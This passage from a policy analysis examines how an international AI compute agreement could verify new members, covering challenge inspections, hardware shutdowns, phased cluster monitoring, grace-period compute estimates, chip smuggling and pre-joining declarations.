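Any party may request a challenge inspection, and the draft has no waiting period for new members. The coalition could therefore inspect a suspected data centre before the register was due, just as the OPCW can inspect a suspected weapons store before a state has declared anything.

The state must give access within 24 hours of the executive council's call for an inspection. During those hours, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. This should make it hard to carry away thousands of chips, but it would do much less to protect the records of a training run, which an operator could delete in minutes.

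The 24 hours start only after the council has agreed, and the draft sets no limit on how long that may take. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The version published by If Anyone Builds It has a council of 15 and requires only a majority. Inspections are harder still to block under the CWC, where they proceed unless the council votes to stop them. The American and Chinese vetoes might not much delay inspections of a new member with no seat on the council, unless one of the two was its ally.

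Both the inspected state and the party that asked for the inspection must also approve the inspectors. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved people ready, but the draft has no rule for a state that rejects every name. A new member would have no approved list on its first day, so the approval requirement could delay the inspections that its joining might prompt. The CWC's rule that 30 days' silence counts as acceptance would help, and the IAEA's power to designate inspectors temporarily would cover those 30 days.

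### Switching off what nobody can verify

Under the draft, if the technical body decides that its methods cannot adequately verify how AI hardware is being used, the owner must switch the hardware off. Inspectors or other approved methods then confirm that it stays off. Chip factories must similarly halt production until tracking is in place.

States can usually delay inspections without losing anything. North Korea ran its reactor for almost six years while it put them off. Under the draft, a state that stalled over monitoring equipment would have idle data centres full of expensive chips earning no money, so its own companies would press it to let the inspectors in. Keeping data centres idle also makes a short deadline more practical, because confirming that a data centre is idle takes far less technology than working out what a running one is computing. Inspectors could do much of it by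 checking the power supply.

A shutdown could do enormous harm, including to users who have done nothing wrong. A hospital could lose an AI service it depends on because the technical body's cameras arrived late. To avoid this, governments might press the technical body to approve weak methods. The United States and China, as council members, could also veto its decisions and keep their own chips running. Smaller members could not, and some would reasonably ask why their data centres should shut down first.

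The rule would be fairer if it took account of the cause of a delay. A state that refuses access should lose the use of its chips, but if the agency is short of staff, it could let existing services continue under temporary restrictions. The draft already allows the technical body to limit the connections between chips. This can leave the chips able to run finished models but too slow to train new ones, at least with 2025 methods.

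### How long the tools would take to build

How soon an agency could monitor chips without stationing people beside them depends mostly on security features built into the chips. These features could report what kind of work a chip is doing or stop it from working without permission. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that features able to withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret would take two to five years, and weaker ones only months.

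Writing more than a year after that estimate, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they started the estimated period again from their own time of writing. On that basis, the strong features would be ready between late 2027 and late 2030. Getting them into the world's data centres would take more time. The 2024 estimate allows four years for producing new chips, while Scher and colleagues hope to refit existing ones in one or two. If these steps happen in sequence, remote monitoring that a suspicious government could trust would arrive between late 2028 and late 2032 with refitted chips, and between late 2031 and late 2034 with new ones. These are informed guesses, and a determined government programme might be faster.

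Simpler tools could come sooner. Belfield describes a way to check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which arrives a few microseconds late if the chip is farther away than it should be. That could expose smuggling, but it wouldn't show what the chip was computing. Software updates could add location tracking to existing chips, but owners could decline to install them. Cameras, seals and power meters already exist, and the IAEA has long used cameras and seals at nuclear sites.

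Waiting for the better tools could make an agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, an agreement would have to cover ever smaller clusters to give the same protection. The limit of 16 H100s they proposed in November 2025 would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years, when Guterres wants a framework ready. They think finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult. Their draft would restrict the research behind this trend, but only once the agreement was in force.

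The draft also concentrates on training because, in August 2025, its drafters saw no obvious sign that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. Models have become far more capable since then. If running them now speeds up AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what the models were doing, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder than monitoring training and perhaps impossible.

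An agreement concluded in the next two or three years would therefore have to rely on on-site inspectors at first. The draft allows for this and lets parties use their own inspectors and intelligence services, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988. The coalition would then not have to recruit a full inspectorate within 120 days. However, a country joining later would receive mainly American and Chinese inspectors, whom some governments might find harder to accept than officials of an international agency.

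## 2025–2026: whether an AI agency should monitor new members at once or in phases

The draft AI agreement sets the same 120-day deadline for a cluster of 20 chips as for one of 200,000. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues set out a different schedule, which starts with the largest clusters because they could finish a prohibited training run soonest and are the hardest to hide. They wrote this schedule for the agreement's first members, but it is also the most detailed guide to how quickly an agency could start monitoring a country that joins later.

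### Largest clusters first

On day 1, national authorities and foreign inspectors would go to every data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip), partly to stop anyone from removing chips. By day 10, the authorities would also be monitoring clusters of more than 1,000. They would find these through sales records, interviews with people who build and maintain data centres, and visits to sites with very high electricity use, such as aluminium smelters. Clusters of more than 100 would follow by day 100. The search for the rest, down to the draft's limit of 16, would last until year 2.

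The table sets each deadline beside the time a cluster would need to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Monitored by | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at the bottom of the range | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP higher in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 0.1 day (100,000 chips) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | 11.7 days |
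| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | 117 days |

The deadlines are early enough for the smallest cluster in each range. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 11.7 days to do the prohibited amount of computation, and monitoring starts by day 10. But a cluster of 9,000 chips could do almost eight times that amount by the same deadline. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need less than three hours to do the prohibited amount, so "day 1" is soon enough only if inspectors are already there when the agreement takes effect.

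To catch every cluster in time, the agency would have to monitor those above 1,000 chips by day 1, those above 100 by about day 11 and the rest by about day 117. The last of these dates is very close to the 120 days in the draft's main text. The single deadline is therefore about right for the smallest clusters and far too late for the others. The appendix is much better for large clusters, but its year-2 date for the smallest conflicts with the main text. (Scher and colleagues may mean that owners report everything by day 100 and that the authorities then look for whatever nobody reported. Parts of the appendix support that reading, but its tables do not.)

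The commentary on the draft also suggests a slower version, in which states would declare clusters above 100,000 chips in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. A data centre with 50,000 chips would have 40 days before it had to be declared, long enough to do more than 170 times the prohibited amount of computing. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that stages might give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

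An owner who knows that inspectors will visit the largest clusters first has a reason to split one up. The draft forbids this, but inspectors might not be there to see it at first. The owner also might not lose much by splitting it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips train one large model together. Inspectors would have until day 10 to reach two such groups, although together the groups equal a cluster that inspectors should reach on day 1.

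The schedule also depends on a lot of work done before the agreement takes effect, when governments would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 chips, preparing buildings to receive relocated chips, installing cameras and training staff. This resembles the INF Treaty, whose 30 days followed six months of preparation. A country that joined later could prepare in the same way, but only if the agreement specified what it should have ready.

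### What one cluster could compute while it waits

Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half their top speed, using a compact number format called FP8. At that rate, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 10,000 of them perform about 10¹⁹. A cluster of 10,000 could therefore perform about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations during a 60-day grace period, which lasts 5.2 million seconds.

The table shows the same calculation for the draft's 120 days and the NPT's 18 months. For comparison, Belfield puts the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

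| Grace period | Closest precedent | Computation by 10,000 H100s | Multiple of the draft's limit | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | CWC declaration | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 52 | 2.6 |
| 120 days | Draft AI agreement | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 104 | 5 |
| 18 months | NPT safeguards agreement | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 470 | 24 |

These are upper limits for a cluster of fixed size. They assume that the chips run without interruption from the first day and that the owner has suitable data and skilled staff. If the chips ran at a quarter of their top speed, every total would halve.

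The cluster could also grow. According to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade. If the cluster grew at that rate, its 18-month total would more than triple, to about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Replacing the H100s with chips twice as fast would double every figure, although an agency that counts in H100-equivalents would then record 20,000.

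If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, sixty days of computing in late 2027 will achieve about as much as 18 months on the same chips in late 2025. A grace period that looked safe when negotiators chose it could therefore be much too long by the time a country joined.

A new member might not need to train a model from scratch, because developers have published many models that anyone can download. The draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement, and 10,000 H100s would reach it in less than three hours.

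### The case for monitoring from the first day

The main reason to start monitoring at once is that forbidden work could be done quickly. Like the IAEA, an AI agency would have to base its detection goals on how long that work takes, which is about a day for a cluster of 10,000 chips.

The work may also get faster. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and later pause development until 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that chips and forbidden software techniques would pile up in the meantime, and that one secret project could then reach superintelligence within a week. This is speculation about the 2030s, but if it is even roughly right, a ten-day stage would be too long.

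*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a similar pause between two countries. If the country that is six months behind secretly breaks the pause at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it does so two years in, it needs only 5.7 months, because both countries have kept adding chips. A 120-day grace period would therefore use up a third of the other country's time to respond to a breach at the start, and more than two thirds of its time to respond to one two years later. The figures are illustrative and rest partly on the AI Futures Project's assumptions. But if chip stocks keep growing, a grace period becomes more dangerous as the agreement gets older, so later members should have less time than the first ones.

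However, a country outside the agreement faces no inspections, so it can get another 60 days of secret computing by joining 60 days later. A grace period therefore gives it no new opportunity to use its existing chips in secret.

Once a country joins, others may sell it chips, share research with it or watch it less closely. The danger of a grace period therefore depends largely on what the new member receives before anyone checks its declaration. The first members' situation is different because they all stop large training runs on the same day, so one that secretly continues gains on all the others.

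Unlike missile silos, AI chips are easy to move. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each count as a covered cluster, and they could fit in a van. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power. If nobody can estimate such a stock to within a factor of five, inspectors who arrive four months late will have little idea what has gone missing.

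Chips that have been moved still need electricity and cooling, so they aren't easy to use. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts, not counting the cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of that size, but are unsure about one with 1,000 chips. A country would therefore struggle to hide a large cluster for long, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need only 12 days to reach the prohibited level.

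Sales records would help to find the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. But Epoch AI's middle estimate implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents, and an untraced 1.5 per cent of those would be 30,000, enough for three clusters of the size used in the calculation above.

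Training a model produces a file containing the model's weights. An owner could train a model during the grace period, copy the file to a drive and delete the logs. Electricity records, which helped the IAEA in South Africa, would show that the chips had been busy, but that alone would not prove the owner had trained a model, because chips are also busy when they serve ordinary customers.

Earlier monitoring solves only part of this problem, since a country could also train and copy a model before it joined. But running a large model for many users, or using thousands of copies for research, still takes a lot of chips, so monitoring how a country uses its chips in later years is as important as arriving early. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing data centres so that weights cannot leave them, and then monitoring the centres closely. This works best if it begins before training does.

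### The case for phases

An agency may not have enough inspectors. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. To keep two inspectors in a data centre day and night, an agency would need to employ about ten, allowing for shifts and leave. For a new member with 30 large data centres, it would need 300, and they would have to be available whenever the state chose to join.

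The cost of monitoring also matters. In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep to the agreement for almost 19 months. Halving the cost extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it leaves them no reason to cooperate even at the start.

But the shortage of inspectors is mainly a reason to postpone visits to small sites. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, say about 99 per cent of the world's relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. If so, a small first team could cover most of a new member's chips. Cameras, of which the IAEA uses more than 1,400, also reduce the need for inspectors.

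AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, code and records of chip use. It argues that this would do the companies little harm because foreign states can already steal most of their secrets.

That argument probably won't persuade a government that is trying to stop the theft. It is even weaker for a new member with no leading AI company. The United States and China would each learn something from inspecting the other, but the new member would open its records to both and might learn nothing in return.

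Military data centres are harder to monitor. In an online discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one reader objected that a classified site would not be open to inspectors. The draft agreement tries to address this by allowing more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners at sensitive sites.

It also helps that the first checks can be narrow. Inspectors can count chips without seeing any code, and they could also check the limits that the draft allows on connections between chips. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre. The slow connection is enough for answering users' questions, because text takes up little space, but the chips cannot efficiently join thousands of others in a training run, which would require exchanging far more data.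 Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables, but they would not need to see the model or anyone's questions.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, or sensors that measure, for example, power use. The methods that depend on people need relatively little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

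That progress was still at an early stage in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended building testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a first design for others to criticise on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

An agency could start without these tools. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft agreement, says in its *Summary* (2026) of their report that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras almost at once. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is much less confident. He points out that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection among tasks that are behind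 schedule or not yet begun.

These views are closer than they look. Counting chips in a declared building is simple, but inspectors need procedures, training and secure equipment to get a reliable count from a government that is trying to cheat, and to avoid leaking secrets. The first visits could still establish how many chips a country has declared well before anyone could be confident about what they were computing. Immature tools are a good reason to wait before drawing conclusions about how a country uses its chips, but they do little to justify delaying the count.

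Friedman thinks a realistic agreement would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse. He doubts that China would accept radical openness or that an American president could quickly impose it on private companies. He notes that Plan A puts the chance of its own scenario at between 3 and 15 per cent.

This is a strong argument against demanding everything at once from the two leading powers. It applies less to a country that joins later, when the other members already accept inspections. Friedman's list of worthwhile first steps also includes managed access to declared civilian clusters, which could start on the day a country joins. He argues mainly for limiting the scope of inspections rather than delaying them.

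A long grace period would also appeal most to a government with something to finish or hide. An honest government that also wanted extra time could do much of its preparation before joining, as South Africa did.

### Declaring before joining

An agreement could require a country to declare its largest clusters before the depositary accepts its ratification. This condition is inferred from the missile treaties, whereas Scher and colleagues suggest only voluntary disclosures before their agreement takes effect.

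The first list might cover only data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents and give the location, number of chips and power supply of each. Other members could check much of this from satellite images before any inspector travelled. Syria produced its first list of chemical weapons in five days. The new member could add smaller clusters within 120 days, once the authorities had traced sales and questioned owners.

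A new member could still submit a false list, but leaving out a very large data centre would be risky because another member might already have photographed it.

### Freezing large training runs

Both of the main published plans already restrict training until inspectors are present. According to Gan, Plan A allows training runs only in audited clusters. The draft agreement requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP can start. A new member that delayed inspections would therefore also delay its own researchers' training runs.

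Until the inspectors arrive, though, a freeze on training is hard to verify. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from power use alone what a cluster is doing if its owner is trying to hide it. A complete shutdown is easier to check, perhaps even from outside, because a large cluster draws much less power and gives off much less heat when it is off.

An agreement could therefore let a new member choose, for each cluster above 10,000 chips, whether to have inspectors there on the day it joins or switch the cluster off until they arrive. This goes further than the draft, which requires a shutdown only after its technical body judges verification inadequate. The precedent is the CWC, which requires work at weapons production plants to stop immediately. An AI shutdown would harm ordinary users more, but a government could avoid the shutdown by inviting inspectors early, as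 long as the agency had people to send.

### Releasing chips after the first inspection

Belfield would make chip exports depend on compliance, but the draft by Scher and colleagues makes them depend on membership. Sales to members have a presumption of approval, while sales to everyone else have a presumption of denial. A country could therefore order chips the day after it joined, up to 120 days before its register was due.

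The technical body would track the new chips into declared buildings, so they would not disappear. But a company could use them for its ordinary business and move its older, undeclared chips to secret work. An agreement could close this gap by starting the presumption of approval only after a baseline inspection. Belfield's proposal already contains this principle, but applying it to each new member's first inspection is an inference from that proposal and from the NPT's ban on supplying nuclear material without safeguards.

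Until its inspection is over, a new member could still use AI by renting computing power in other members' data centres, where the coalition can monitor its use. The draft does not prohibit even non-members from doing this.

The agency would need its own deadline, or a country could lose months of chip deliveries because no inspector was free. For example, if no inspector had come within 30 days of a complete declaration, sales to the declared sites could go ahead. The draft already has a stricter rule for chipmaking machines, because a factory could keep producing chips for years after its owner left the agreement. Every member of the executive council must approve sales of those machines, and that approval could reasonably come much later than the first inspection.

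For a country that does not need to import chips, the freeze on training would matter more.

### Lighter duties for countries with few chips

Most countries that join an AI agreement would have few large clusters or none. The draft lets the technical body vary its methods according to how likely a cluster is to be used for AI work, but it has no special status for countries with little computing power. The idea of such a status is an inference from the IAEA's small quantities protocols and the CWC's phasing by risk.

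A limit for lighter duties would have to apply to the country's total stock of chips. The draft would exempt a hundred separate sets of 16 chips, which total 1,600. If their owners could link them efficiently, the chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. The draft forbids such linking, but an agency that never visited the country would find it hard to detect.

A country with lighter duties should still have to make a declaration, which the original small quantities protocol does not require. A country with no covered clusters could say so in one page, which the agency could compare with sales records.

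A country can also stop being small within a year or two if a foreign company builds a data centre there, perhaps because it expects little inspection. The draft requires members to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. If a shipment would take the country over the limit, that notice could trigger the end of its lighter status before delivery, and inspectors could be there to count the chips as they arrive.
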